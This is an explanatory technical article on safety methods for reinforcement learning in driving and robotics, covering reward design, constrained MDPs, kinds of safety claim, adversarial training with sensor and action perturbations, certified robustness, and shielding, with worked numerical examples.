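# Safety mechanisms for reinforcement learning in cars, medicine and aviation: adversarial training, shielding and their limits

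## Reinforcement learning and what counts as a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, tries an action, observes the result and receives a numerical score. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers use the method to build controllers for cars and aircraft, and to work out drug doses or ventilator settings for patients. A single bad action in any of these settings can kill someone, and the method itself does not prevent the agent from taking it.

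Adversarial training and shielding are two responses to this problem. Adversarial training exposes the agent to worst-case disturbances while it learns. A shield checks each action at run time and replaces unsafe ones. Whether either makes a controller "safe" depends on the meaning of the word, which researchers use for at least four different claims.

### A car closing on slower traffic

A car might be travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20. Ten times a second, the car's controller reads the *state*, which here consists of the gap and the two speeds, and chooses an *action*. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give their simulated cars seven acceleration settings, from braking at 4 metres per second squared to speeding up at the same rate. The lorry may hold its speed or brake, so the next state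 depends partly on chance.

The agent also receives a *reward*. In *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a motion planner for self-driving cars, the reward is very simple. It equals the rate of progress if there is no collision and −1 if there is. Emergency braking with one car ahead and another behind needs a more detailed reward. The one in *How to Brake?* (2025) includes a large penalty proportional to the relative speed of a collision, and further penalties for a high risk of collision and for jerky control.

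The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted. The agent learns to maximise the return because an action can earn a good reward and still lead to a crash. The car is gaining 10 metres a second on the lorry, and at full braking of 4 m/s² it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to match the lorry's speed. If it keeps its speed until the gap is 12 metres, every available action ends in a crash, even though every reward until then was good. The mistake was not braking earlier, and the agent can learn to avoid it only from a total that includes the crash.

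In formal terms the car and its surroundings make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as a tuple

$$M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ the reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, the discount factor. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

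$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a controller measures the gap to a lorry but not the lorry's speed, the assumption fails, because the same gap may be opening or closing.

The agent is not given $P$, so it has to find out what its actions do by trying them. Researchers call this *exploration*, and some of what the agent tries will be dangerous. It also needs a lot of practice. The two policies of Sisask and colleagues went through the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, far more than anyone could safely collect on real roads. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that an agent may still choose an unsafe action even when it stops exploring and acts on its best current knowledge.

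### Why a good average is compatible with crashes

Suppose the reward from *CorrectionPlanner* applies to whole trips. A cautious policy keeps a long gap, covers 90% of the route in the time allowed and never crashes, so its expected return is 0.90. A bold policy covers the whole route but crashes with probability $p$. Its expected return is $(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-1) = 1 - 2p$, which exceeds 0.90 when $p$ is below 5%. A policy that crashes on one trip in 25 scores 0.92, so a learner that works perfectly will select it over the cautious one.

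A heavier penalty helps, up to a point. If the penalty for a crash is $C$ instead of 1, the bold policy still scores higher whenever $p < 0.1/(1+C)$. To lower that threshold to one crash in a million trips, $C$ has to be about 100,000 times the value of a completed trip. The agent also learns from the penalty only if it crashes during training. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 training trips without a crash, and the penalty then has no effect on the average over those trips, however large it is.

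Actual driving rewards have been much too lenient. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared three trips under published reward functions: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash above the parked car. The researchers also worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked come out equal. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

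One objection to a heavy penalty is that an agent which still drives badly learns to stay parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving gets better.

Newer rewards may still have this problem. *CorrectionPlanner*'s rule scores a parked car at 0 and a crash at −1, but driving still scores better on average than parking as long as fewer than half of all trips end in a crash. The planner also learns from expert demonstrations, so the reward is not the only influence on how it drives. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, a car loses at most 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second and gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. A crash therefore cancels the reward from at most eight waypoints, or roughly forty seconds of driving, and the car also loses whatever it would have gained if the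 run had continued.

### Four kinds of safety claim

It seems better, then, to state the safety requirement separately from the reward. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguished three levels of safety constraint: hard, probabilistic, and those that a method merely encourages or meets on average. Test results support a different kind of claim.

The strongest claim is that *no violation can occur within a model*. The designer writes the requirement as a quantity that must never rise above zero, such as the required gap minus the actual gap, and proves that it stays there at every step, whatever happens in the model. Altitude limits for drones suit this form. The proof covers only the model. If the model assumes that the lorry never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, and the lorry stops faster than that because it hits a bridge pier, the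 car may crash even though the proof is valid. The proof doesn't cover perception either, so a system can avoid every state marked "collision" while its camera misclassifies what is on the road. Such proofs also have demanding requirements, which include accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). The review recommends hard constraints where even one violation would be catastrophic.

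A weaker claim puts *a bound on the probability of violation*. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\Pr(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of safe states, $T$ the length of the run and $\delta$ the risk that the designer accepts. The words "for all" matter a great deal. Brunke and colleagues state their probabilistic constraint for each time step, and an hour of driving at ten decisions a second has 36,000 of those. If each step is safe with probability 99.99%, independently of the others, the chance of an hour without a violation is about 3%. A bound for the whole run avoids this trap, but someone still has to choose $T$, since over unlimited time even very rare events become all but certain. The bound is also only as good as the probabilities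 that went into it.

*A constraint met on average* is the most common formulation in research. A *constrained MDP* adds to the reward a cost $c(s,a)$, such as 1 for every step spent too close to the car in front, and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Most algorithms for this problem are forms of constrained reinforcement learning that do without an explicit model of the environment, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as their main advantage. The usual one replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost $c$. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it if the average cost exceeds $d$ and lowering it if the average cost is below $d$. The designer no longer has to guess a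 penalty like $C$ above. But $\lambda$ takes time to settle, and Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies often break the limit during training. Mestres and colleagues present an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps violations of the limit small throughout training if the first policy is safe, although their tests on a humanoid robot and a small drone did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

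When damage can add up within a run, a policy can keep average damage within a limit and still exceed that limit in many runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy MDP in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops the damage. With an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is exactly 5, but a third of all episodes exceed 5 and about one in eight exceed 10. If the only damage is a crash that counts as 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, the average damage equals the crash probability, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

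Discounting weakens the claim further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a crash fifty seconds from now counts less than 1% as much as a crash now, so a policy can meet the limit by postponing the harm. Even a theorem that holds "with high probability" may bound only an average. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability refers to the randomness of learning, and the theorem limits expected cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) rejects positive cost limits for tasks in which no violation is acceptable. Researchers accept averages partly because they are easier to certify than bounds on probability, which depend on rare bad runs, as *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains.

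Finally, *a failure rate measured in tests* needs no model or theorem. Gigaflow, a system in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, reportedly averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. That figure describes traffic in which every car runs the same policy. Small samples also leave the true failure rate uncertain. After 1,000 independent trips without a crash, a true rate of 3 crashes per 1,000 trips is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. For road tests, California requires companies to report how often the automatic system hands over to the safety driver or the driver takes control. Knox and colleagues note that a driver who steps in early makes this figure worse but improves the collision figure by preventing collisions.

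### Where the two mechanisms act

In adversarial training, an adversary, which may be a second learning program, tries to lower the agent's return. It disturbs the agent's sensors, its actions or the traffic around it, within stated limits, and the agent learns to do as well as it can in the worst case (a minimax problem). After training, the policy runs unsupervised. The method directly supports a measured failure rate under the tested disturbances, but proving that no permitted disturbance can cause a crash requires separate verification. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertainty and hostile disturbances, from safe reinforcement learning, which deals with explicit constraints. Without such constraints, an agent that maximizes its worst-case return can still accept risk in exchange for progress.

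Shielding acts at run time, and often in training too, where it can prevent dangerous exploration. The shield is separate from the policy and has its own model of whatever matters for safety. In the example, it would allow any action at 60 metres and force full braking some way before 12.5 metres. It can support either a claim that no violation occurs within the model or a bound on the probability of one, depending on what the designer knows. According to Goodall and colleagues, exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, or a conservative model of them, allows a hard guarantee. Known transition probabilities allow a numerical bound on risk, and a model learned from data gives only statistical confidence.

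### Distribution shift

All of this assumes that the conditions in use resemble those in training or in the model. A difference between them is called *distribution shift*. The transition probabilities may change, as they do on a wet road. The agent may encounter states it never saw in training, or its sensors may begin to report familiar states differently.

Sisask and colleagues ran into several of these at once. They trained their policies on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and tested them in CARLA, a simulator with other roads and more complicated vehicle physics. Early versions steered too much or too little and made no progress there until the researchers trained them with hidden random errors of up to 10% in the strength of steering and acceleration. Even then, their Transformer policy scored 29 on one set of CARLA routes, against 93 for Gigaflow, which had trained on CARLA's maps. The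 policies were also a tenth of Gigaflow's size and had no reward for stopping at stop signs, so shift does not explain the whole gap. But some cars froze in tight turns of a kind the researchers suspect was missing from the training map. And of 110 red-light violations they inspected, about 84% occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as an offence and the training simulator did not.

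A proof about a model still holds after such a change only if the model already allowed for it. A bound on probability or average cost is calculated from the old transition probabilities and may fail under new ones, as happened when constrained policies for insulin dosing were applied to new patients. The obvious defence is to train under a wider range of conditions. Sisask and colleagues drew their steering errors at random, whereas in adversarial training an opponent chooses the most damaging errors.

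## How adversarial training works

The designer decides in advance which disturbances the adversary may use, such as a sensor error of at most 2 metres, and these make up the *perturbation set*. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return when the adversary does as much damage as the set allows:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{B}}\ J(\pi, \nu)$$

Here $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing disturbances, $\mathcal{B}$ limits those disturbances to the perturbation set, and $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected return when policy $\pi$ faces that adversary. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the adversary can tailor its disturbances to the policy. Suppose one driving policy earns a return of 95 in normal conditions and 10 under the worst permitted disturbance, while another earns 85 and 70. Ordinary training would select the first policy, but adversarial training would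 select the second.

### What the adversary may change

The car closing on a lorry at 10 metres a second needed 12.5 metres to match the lorry's speed at full braking. An adversary can make that distance unsafe by falsifying the *observation*, meaning what the sensors report. If the reported gap can be 2 metres too long, a car that starts braking at a reading of 12.5 metres may be only 10.5 metres from the lorry. A safe policy has to start braking at a reading of 14.5 metres.

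The adversary may also interfere with the agent's action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) covers a formulation in which the car carries out a mixture $(1-\delta)a + \delta a'$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $a'$. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the adversary accelerates as hard as the agent brakes, 4 m/s² of braking becomes 3.2 m/s² and the car needs 15.6 metres to stop. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), Nie, Fu and colleagues instead let the adversary add an error of limited size to each action.

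Or the physics may change. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs 16.7 metres. The formal model for this is the *robust MDP*, in which the environment picks the transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ and always picks the worst. The agent still sees the true state. The *value* of a state, which is the return the agent can expect from there on, then satisfies

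$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

When there are few enough states to list, a computer can solve this by repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an initial guess. But Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that sets of this kind, where the environment chooses separately for every state and action, tend to produce overcautious policies. For example, such an environment can make the road icy whenever the car brakes and dry whenever it accelerates.

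### From pushing a robot to falsifying its sensors

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies trained in simulation to keep working when masses and friction differed from those in training. They reasoned that such differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes motion. They therefore trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot, which avoided having to list every parameter that might be wrong. The adversary pushed a simulated one-legged hopper on the foot, a two-legged walker on both feet and a pendulum at its centre. At each step, both policies observed the true state and chose an action, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the first policy's.

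The researchers alternated between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent, for 500 rounds with most of the robots. They kept updating the adversary because the agent could overfit to the pushes of a fixed one. The main setting is the size of the force the adversary can apply. If it is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is unreasonably large, the adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

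When the number of states and actions is finite, this game has an equilibrium at which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. Neural networks that learn in turns may never reach it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found instability even in simple linear problems. The adversaries a policy meets in training may therefore not include the worst one.

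Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the same idea to sensor errors. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), repeats four steps:

1. With the adversary fixed, run the agent in the simulator. At each step the adversary reads the true state and proposes a shift, the program trims the shift to the permitted size, and the agent acts on the false observation that results.
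2. Improve the policy, using the false observations, the actions and the rewards.
3. With the new policy fixed, run the simulator again. Record the true states, the adversary's shifts and the rewards with their signs reversed.
4. Improve the adversary from that record and go back to step 1.

The adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It sees the true state, treats the agent as part of its environment, and needs no access to the inside of the agent's policy network. The agent's problem is harder because it sees only what the adversary shows it. Its task is a *partially observable* MDP, in which memory helps. If the reported gap jumps from 40 metres to 30 and back within a fifth of a second, a car can infer an error only if it remembers the first reading.

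Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents whose networks have a memory. They illustrated the benefit of memory with a small grid containing traps, where the adversary can replace the agent's observed position with a neighbouring cell. The policy that is optimal without an adversary repeatedly ran into a trap, even though the researchers had computed it exactly, without the errors a neural network might introduce. A policy with eight memory states did almost as well as if there had been no adversary.

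### The state-adversarial MDP

ATLA builds on the *state-adversarial MDP*, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This model adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. In their experiments, the set held every observation in which no measurement was off by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. The false observation doesn't change the world, just as a satellite positioning error doesn't move the car.

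For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The adversary picks the false observation $\hat s$, the policy chooses an action from $\hat s$, and the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. In a small problem, a computer can therefore calculate exactly how badly a given policy can do.

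Finding the best policy is harder. The paper gives an example with three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. In each, the agent can stay or move on, from $S_1$ to $S_2$ to $S_3$ and back to $S_1$. It earns 1 for leaving $S_1$, 1 for each step it stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The adversary can report any state to the agent as any other.

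Without an adversary, the best policy leaves $S_1$ and then stays put, which has a value of 100 from every state. Under attack, the same policy has a value of 0. When the agent is in $S_1$, the adversary reports $S_2$, so the agent stays and earns no reward. When the agent is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary reports $S_1$, so the agent moves and again earns no reward. The adversary has no influence on a policy that ignores the reported state and chooses between staying and moving with equal probability. That policy takes the rewarded action half the time, so its value is 50.

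| Policy | Value under attack from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave $S_1$, stay elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move half the time, at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten, at random | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same equation. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one, but here no deterministic policy does as well as the coin-flip policy from every starting state.

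This example also has no policy that is best from every state. Always staying earns the full 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, so a policy that was best everywhere would have to match that and also earn something from $S_1$. To earn anything from $S_1$, it must sometimes move in response to some report. The adversary can then give the same report in $S_2$ and make the agent leave. The designer therefore has to decide which states matter more, for instance by averaging over likely starting points. The result applies to policies without memory, and Zhang and colleagues suggest policies that use past observations as one possible solution.

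Attacks on actions don't create this conflict, because the agent knows its true state and can decide what to do in $S_1$ without affecting what it does in $S_2$. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of their procedure, which uses tables of values instead of neural networks, converges to an optimal policy.

### Penalising policies that react too sharply

The coin toss resists attack because the action does not depend on the observation. A useful policy has to depend on it, but a small change in the observation need not change the action much. The usual measure of such a change is the *total variation distance*, $D_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If a policy brakes with probability 0.7 at the true reading and 0.6 at a false one, and otherwise coasts, the distance is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues give this bound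 on the return that the strongest adversary can take away:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is $2 \times (1 + 9{,}900)$, or about 19,800. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so an adversary can reduce the return by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below 200/19,800, or about 0.01.

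The published constant is also slightly wrong, because the original proof leaves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of one term. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects it to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. The new figure is 20,000, and the threshold stays at 0.01.

The figure of 20,000 is the product of 100 and 200. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on future steps add up to 100. If one changed action can turn every later reward from 1 to −1, it lowers the discounted total by 200. An adversary that can change the action with probability $d$ at each step therefore causes a total loss of at most $100 \times 200 \times d$. This bound assumes that any wrong action could be disastrous, which is realistic 12.5 metres behind the lorry but far too pessimistic at 60 metres. In general the threshold is $1-\gamma$,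 so it gets stricter the more weight future rewards carry.

A distance of 0.01 is very small. If a policy draws its braking from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the worst permitted sensor error can shift the average by only about 0.025 m/s² before the distance exceeds 0.01. For a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1, so a single state in which the adversary can change the action makes the bound useless. The version by Andam and colleagues is less strict because it averages the distance over the states the policy visits.

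In practice, the bound mainly justifies adding a penalty, or *regulariser*, to training. The program looks for the observation in $B(s)$ that changes the policy's behaviour most and adds the size of that change, times a chosen weight, to the quantity it minimises. For continuous actions such as steering, the penalty grows with the distance between the average actions at the true and false observations. For a choice among a few actions, the penalty trains the policy to keep the best action rated at least slightly above the others under every permitted error. Simple gradient methods cannot start this search at the true observation, because the difference and its slope are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper limit on the difference.

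Smoothing an agent's response to each observation does not teach it to choose a safer route. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate this with a valley that has a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. In fog the wide bridge may be the better choice, but the agent has to consider long-term consequences to learn this. Training against ATLA's learned adversary pushes the agent to do so, and ATLA's researchers got their best results by combining this training with the smoothness penalty.

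### Certified robustness

The upper limit comes from *convex relaxation*, a technique that encloses each curved function in a network between simpler bounds and follows a range of inputs through the network at once. This gives an interval for each output that contains its value for every observation in $B(s)$. Suppose a policy scores braking at 5 and coasting at 3. If the intervals are 4.2 to 5.9 for braking and 2.1 to 3.8 for coasting, no permitted error can change the choice, and the action is *certified*.

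Testing with attacks gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If an attack cuts the return to 40, the worst case is 40 or lower, but a failed attack doesn't show that the next one will also fail. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each method in each test environment, compared with between 30 and 216 in the earlier studies they mention. A search of that size is much less likely to miss a weakness, but it still can't certify that no stronger attack exists.

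Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of a policy for the video game Pong, and both scored the maximum of 21 points under attack. Certificates covered every action that one version took in the test games, so changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range could not have altered those games. None of the other version's actions were certified, but this does not prove that it had a weakness, because the calculated intervals are often wider than necessary. In another game, RoadRunner, attacks did not lower one policy's score even though certificates covered only 47.5% of its actions.

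In Pong, certifying the actions also certified the score because no action could change at all. If a certificate only limits how far a steering angle can change, someone still has to work out where slightly different angles would take the car over hundreds of steps. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues judged a certified return to be out of reach for most tasks. A certificate also covers only the perturbation set, and dirt on a camera lens can change a pixel by far more than 1/255. It does not show that an action is good either, since a policy that accelerates into the lorry whatever its sensors report would have every action certified.

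### Changes to the training loop since 2025

Alternating training needs about twice as many simulated steps as ordinary training because the agent and the adversary each need their own runs. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra runs by using the agent's own value estimates to find the most damaging false observations. They prove that these estimates are enough because, for a fixed policy, the adversary's value for a state is the agent's value with the sign reversed. Nie and colleagues do something similar for actions by searching for the worst small error each time they update their value estimates.

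Andam and colleagues automatically set the weight on the smoothness penalty, which researchers usually choose by trial and error. The designer specifies what share of its return the policy may lose under attack, such as 20%. Training then adjusts the weight based on the estimated loss, much as methods for constrained MDPs adjust $\lambda$. The estimate leaves out part of the theoretical bound, so the policy can still exceed the limit.

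An adversary that only tries to lower the return may not test a separate safety constraint. *TCRL* (2026) therefore trains the agent on both reward and an estimate of the worst-case safety cost. It also assumes that disturbances are linked over time rather than chosen independently at each step.

Other changes keep the adversary from overpowering the agent, a problem Pinto and colleagues warned about. If an adversary keeps knocking a simulated walker over, the agent experiences a lot of falling and little walking. Wu and colleagues lower the adversary's reward when the walker is already in a risky state, for instance with its torso too low. The adversary then pushes hard when the walker is steady and eases off when it is about to fall. On a running task, this produced higher and steadier returns than an adversary without the risk term, while pushing harder in risky states made training unstable.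 A possible drawback for safety is that the agent gets less practice at recovering from disturbances in the states where recovery matters most.

Schott and colleagues set the limit by how much reward remains within reach. They call an attack *reward-preserving* if an agent that adapts to it can still obtain at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and the normal return. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the constant in the bound.) The condition applies to every state and action:

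$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

Each $Q$ is the best return an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the normal return is 100, the worst case is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68. The adversary can therefore disturb the agent heavily on open ground, but only slightly on a narrow bridge with no way round. For large problems nobody knows the exact values, so a neural network estimates the return at each attack strength. The program then keeps most of its attacks below the largest strength that meets the condition.

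The experiments used one simulated running robot, with attacks only on its observations. Training at a fixed attack strength produced policies that did well mainly at that strength. Reward-preserving training with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave higher returns than training at random strengths, with no attack and at every attack strength tested.

The same setting also affects how much danger the agent will accept. According to Schott and colleagues, the agent switches to a safer route roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions. For example, if the wide bridge scores 10 points less than the narrow one in normal conditions but 12 more in the worst case, the agent takes the wide bridge under the full minimax objective, where $\alpha$ is 0. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, the gain would have to exceed 15 points, so the agent stays on the narrow bridge.

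## What adversarial training costs and which attacks still succeed

Adversarial training often raises a policy's *robust return*, the return it earns under attack, but lowers its *natural return*, the return it earns without an adversary. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured both on four simulated robots in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They argue that much of the drop in natural return happens because training gets stuck at poor policies, and that better training can avoid it.

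### Four robots and six attacks

The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. All four earn reward mainly for moving forwards. The adversary could falsify each sensor reading slightly, by at most 0.05 for the walker and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Results vary a lot between training runs, so the researchers trained 17 agents with each method and reported results for the median agent.

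They then attacked the agents in six ways. The simplest attack added random noise. Another steered the agent towards actions with low values by its own estimates, a third changed its actions as much as possible, and a fourth used new value estimates that took attacks into account. The last two used adversaries trained against the agent. One was the adversary from ATLA, and the other learned which way to push the agent's action, then calculated a sensor error to produce that push. Training these adversaries takes a lot of computation, so only the median agent faced them.

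Each cell below gives the natural return, then the lowest average return under any of the six attacks. "Worst-case training" is the plain minimax method, and the smoothness penalty is the one Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Smoothness penalty | Bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
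| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

In HalfCheetah, worst-case training raised the robust return from −213 to 1,079 but cut the natural return by 72%, from 5,048 to 1,412. The drop was larger on a more complicated humanoid robot, where the natural return was 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary training. The smoothness penalty reduced the natural return far less, so the 72% figure applies to the plain minimax method, not to all adversarial training.

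A policy can also look robust because its return is already low without an attack. In Ant, the worst-case policy lost less than 4% of its return under attack, but its return before the attack was only a third of what ordinary training achieved.

### Why training gets stuck

Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which no policy is best from every starting state once an adversary can falsify the observations. Li and colleagues restrict the adversary to observations that leave the best action unchanged. The policy that is best without an adversary can then take the same action whatever the adversary shows, so it is also best under attack, and robustness does not require giving up performance when there is no attack.

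The restriction excludes a sensor error that matters for safety. At a true gap of 12.5 metres, the car behind the lorry has to brake fully, whereas at 14.5 metres it still has some room. A 2-metre error therefore changes the best action just when braking becomes urgent. The robot experiments limited the size of the errors, but that doesn't guarantee that the errors met the restriction.

Training may not find a policy that is both robust and optimal, even when one exists. It improves a policy through many small changes, so it can stop at a *local optimum*, where every small change makes the result worse. Strong adversaries create more local optima.

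One of the paper's examples has a poor state and a good state, and the agent can work or rest in each. In the poor state, the reward per step is −0.45 for working and −0.1 for resting, but working gives a 30% chance of reaching the good state, compared with 1% for resting. In the good state, the reward is 0.5 per step for either action, and working gives an 80% chance of staying there, compared with 1% for resting. The best policy is to work in both states. The adversary can report either state as the other, but this has no effect on that policy because the action is the same in both.

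Suppose training starts from a policy that always rests. Without an adversary, the agent can first learn to work in the good state, where working carries no extra penalty. Once it stays there longer, working in the poor state becomes worthwhile too. The adversary blocks the first step by swapping the two observations as soon as the agent works a little more often when it observes the good state. The agent then works in the poor state and rests in the good one, which is the worst combination.

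Working a little more in both states doesn't help, because the agent loses reward reaching the good state and soon leaves it. According to the paper's formulas, an agent that works equally often in both states beats one that always rests only if it works more than 60% of the time. Training by small steps therefore stays at the resting policy, which has a value of −0.65, while the best policy has a value of 1.03. About a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor local optimum of this kind.

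The robot results fit this account. Worst-case training aims for the highest possible return under attack, but in HalfCheetah it reached 1,079, while another policy reached 3,181 under the same attacks.

### What the bilevel method recovers

The policy that scored 3,181 came from the researchers' *bilevel* method, in which the adversary picks the false observation that most changes the agent's choice of action, whether or not the change does harm. The agent still learns to maximize its reward under those observations. Because this adversary is usually weaker than the worst one, fewer small improvements look like mistakes. Li and colleagues also mix in some ordinary training. The full procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training, similar to other robust methods.

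Both changes contribute. In HalfCheetah, mixing ordinary training into the minimax method raised the natural return to 4,997 but left the robust return at about 1,085. Changing only the adversary's goal gave a natural return of 3,619 and a robust return of 3,337. Making both changes gave a natural return of 4,837 and a robust return of 3,181.

The trade-off between natural and robust return is smaller but remains, and the designer still sets the weight on the adversarial part of training. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered HalfCheetah's natural return from 5,133 to 3,843 and raised its robust return from 749 to 3,436. The 3,181 figure is an average over 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 1,593, so some of those episodes went much worse.

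### Results depend on the attacker

A stronger attack could lower any of these robust returns. The bilevel method's return on Ant stayed at or above 4,171 under the four attacks that need less computation, but a learned adversary reduced it to 2,825.

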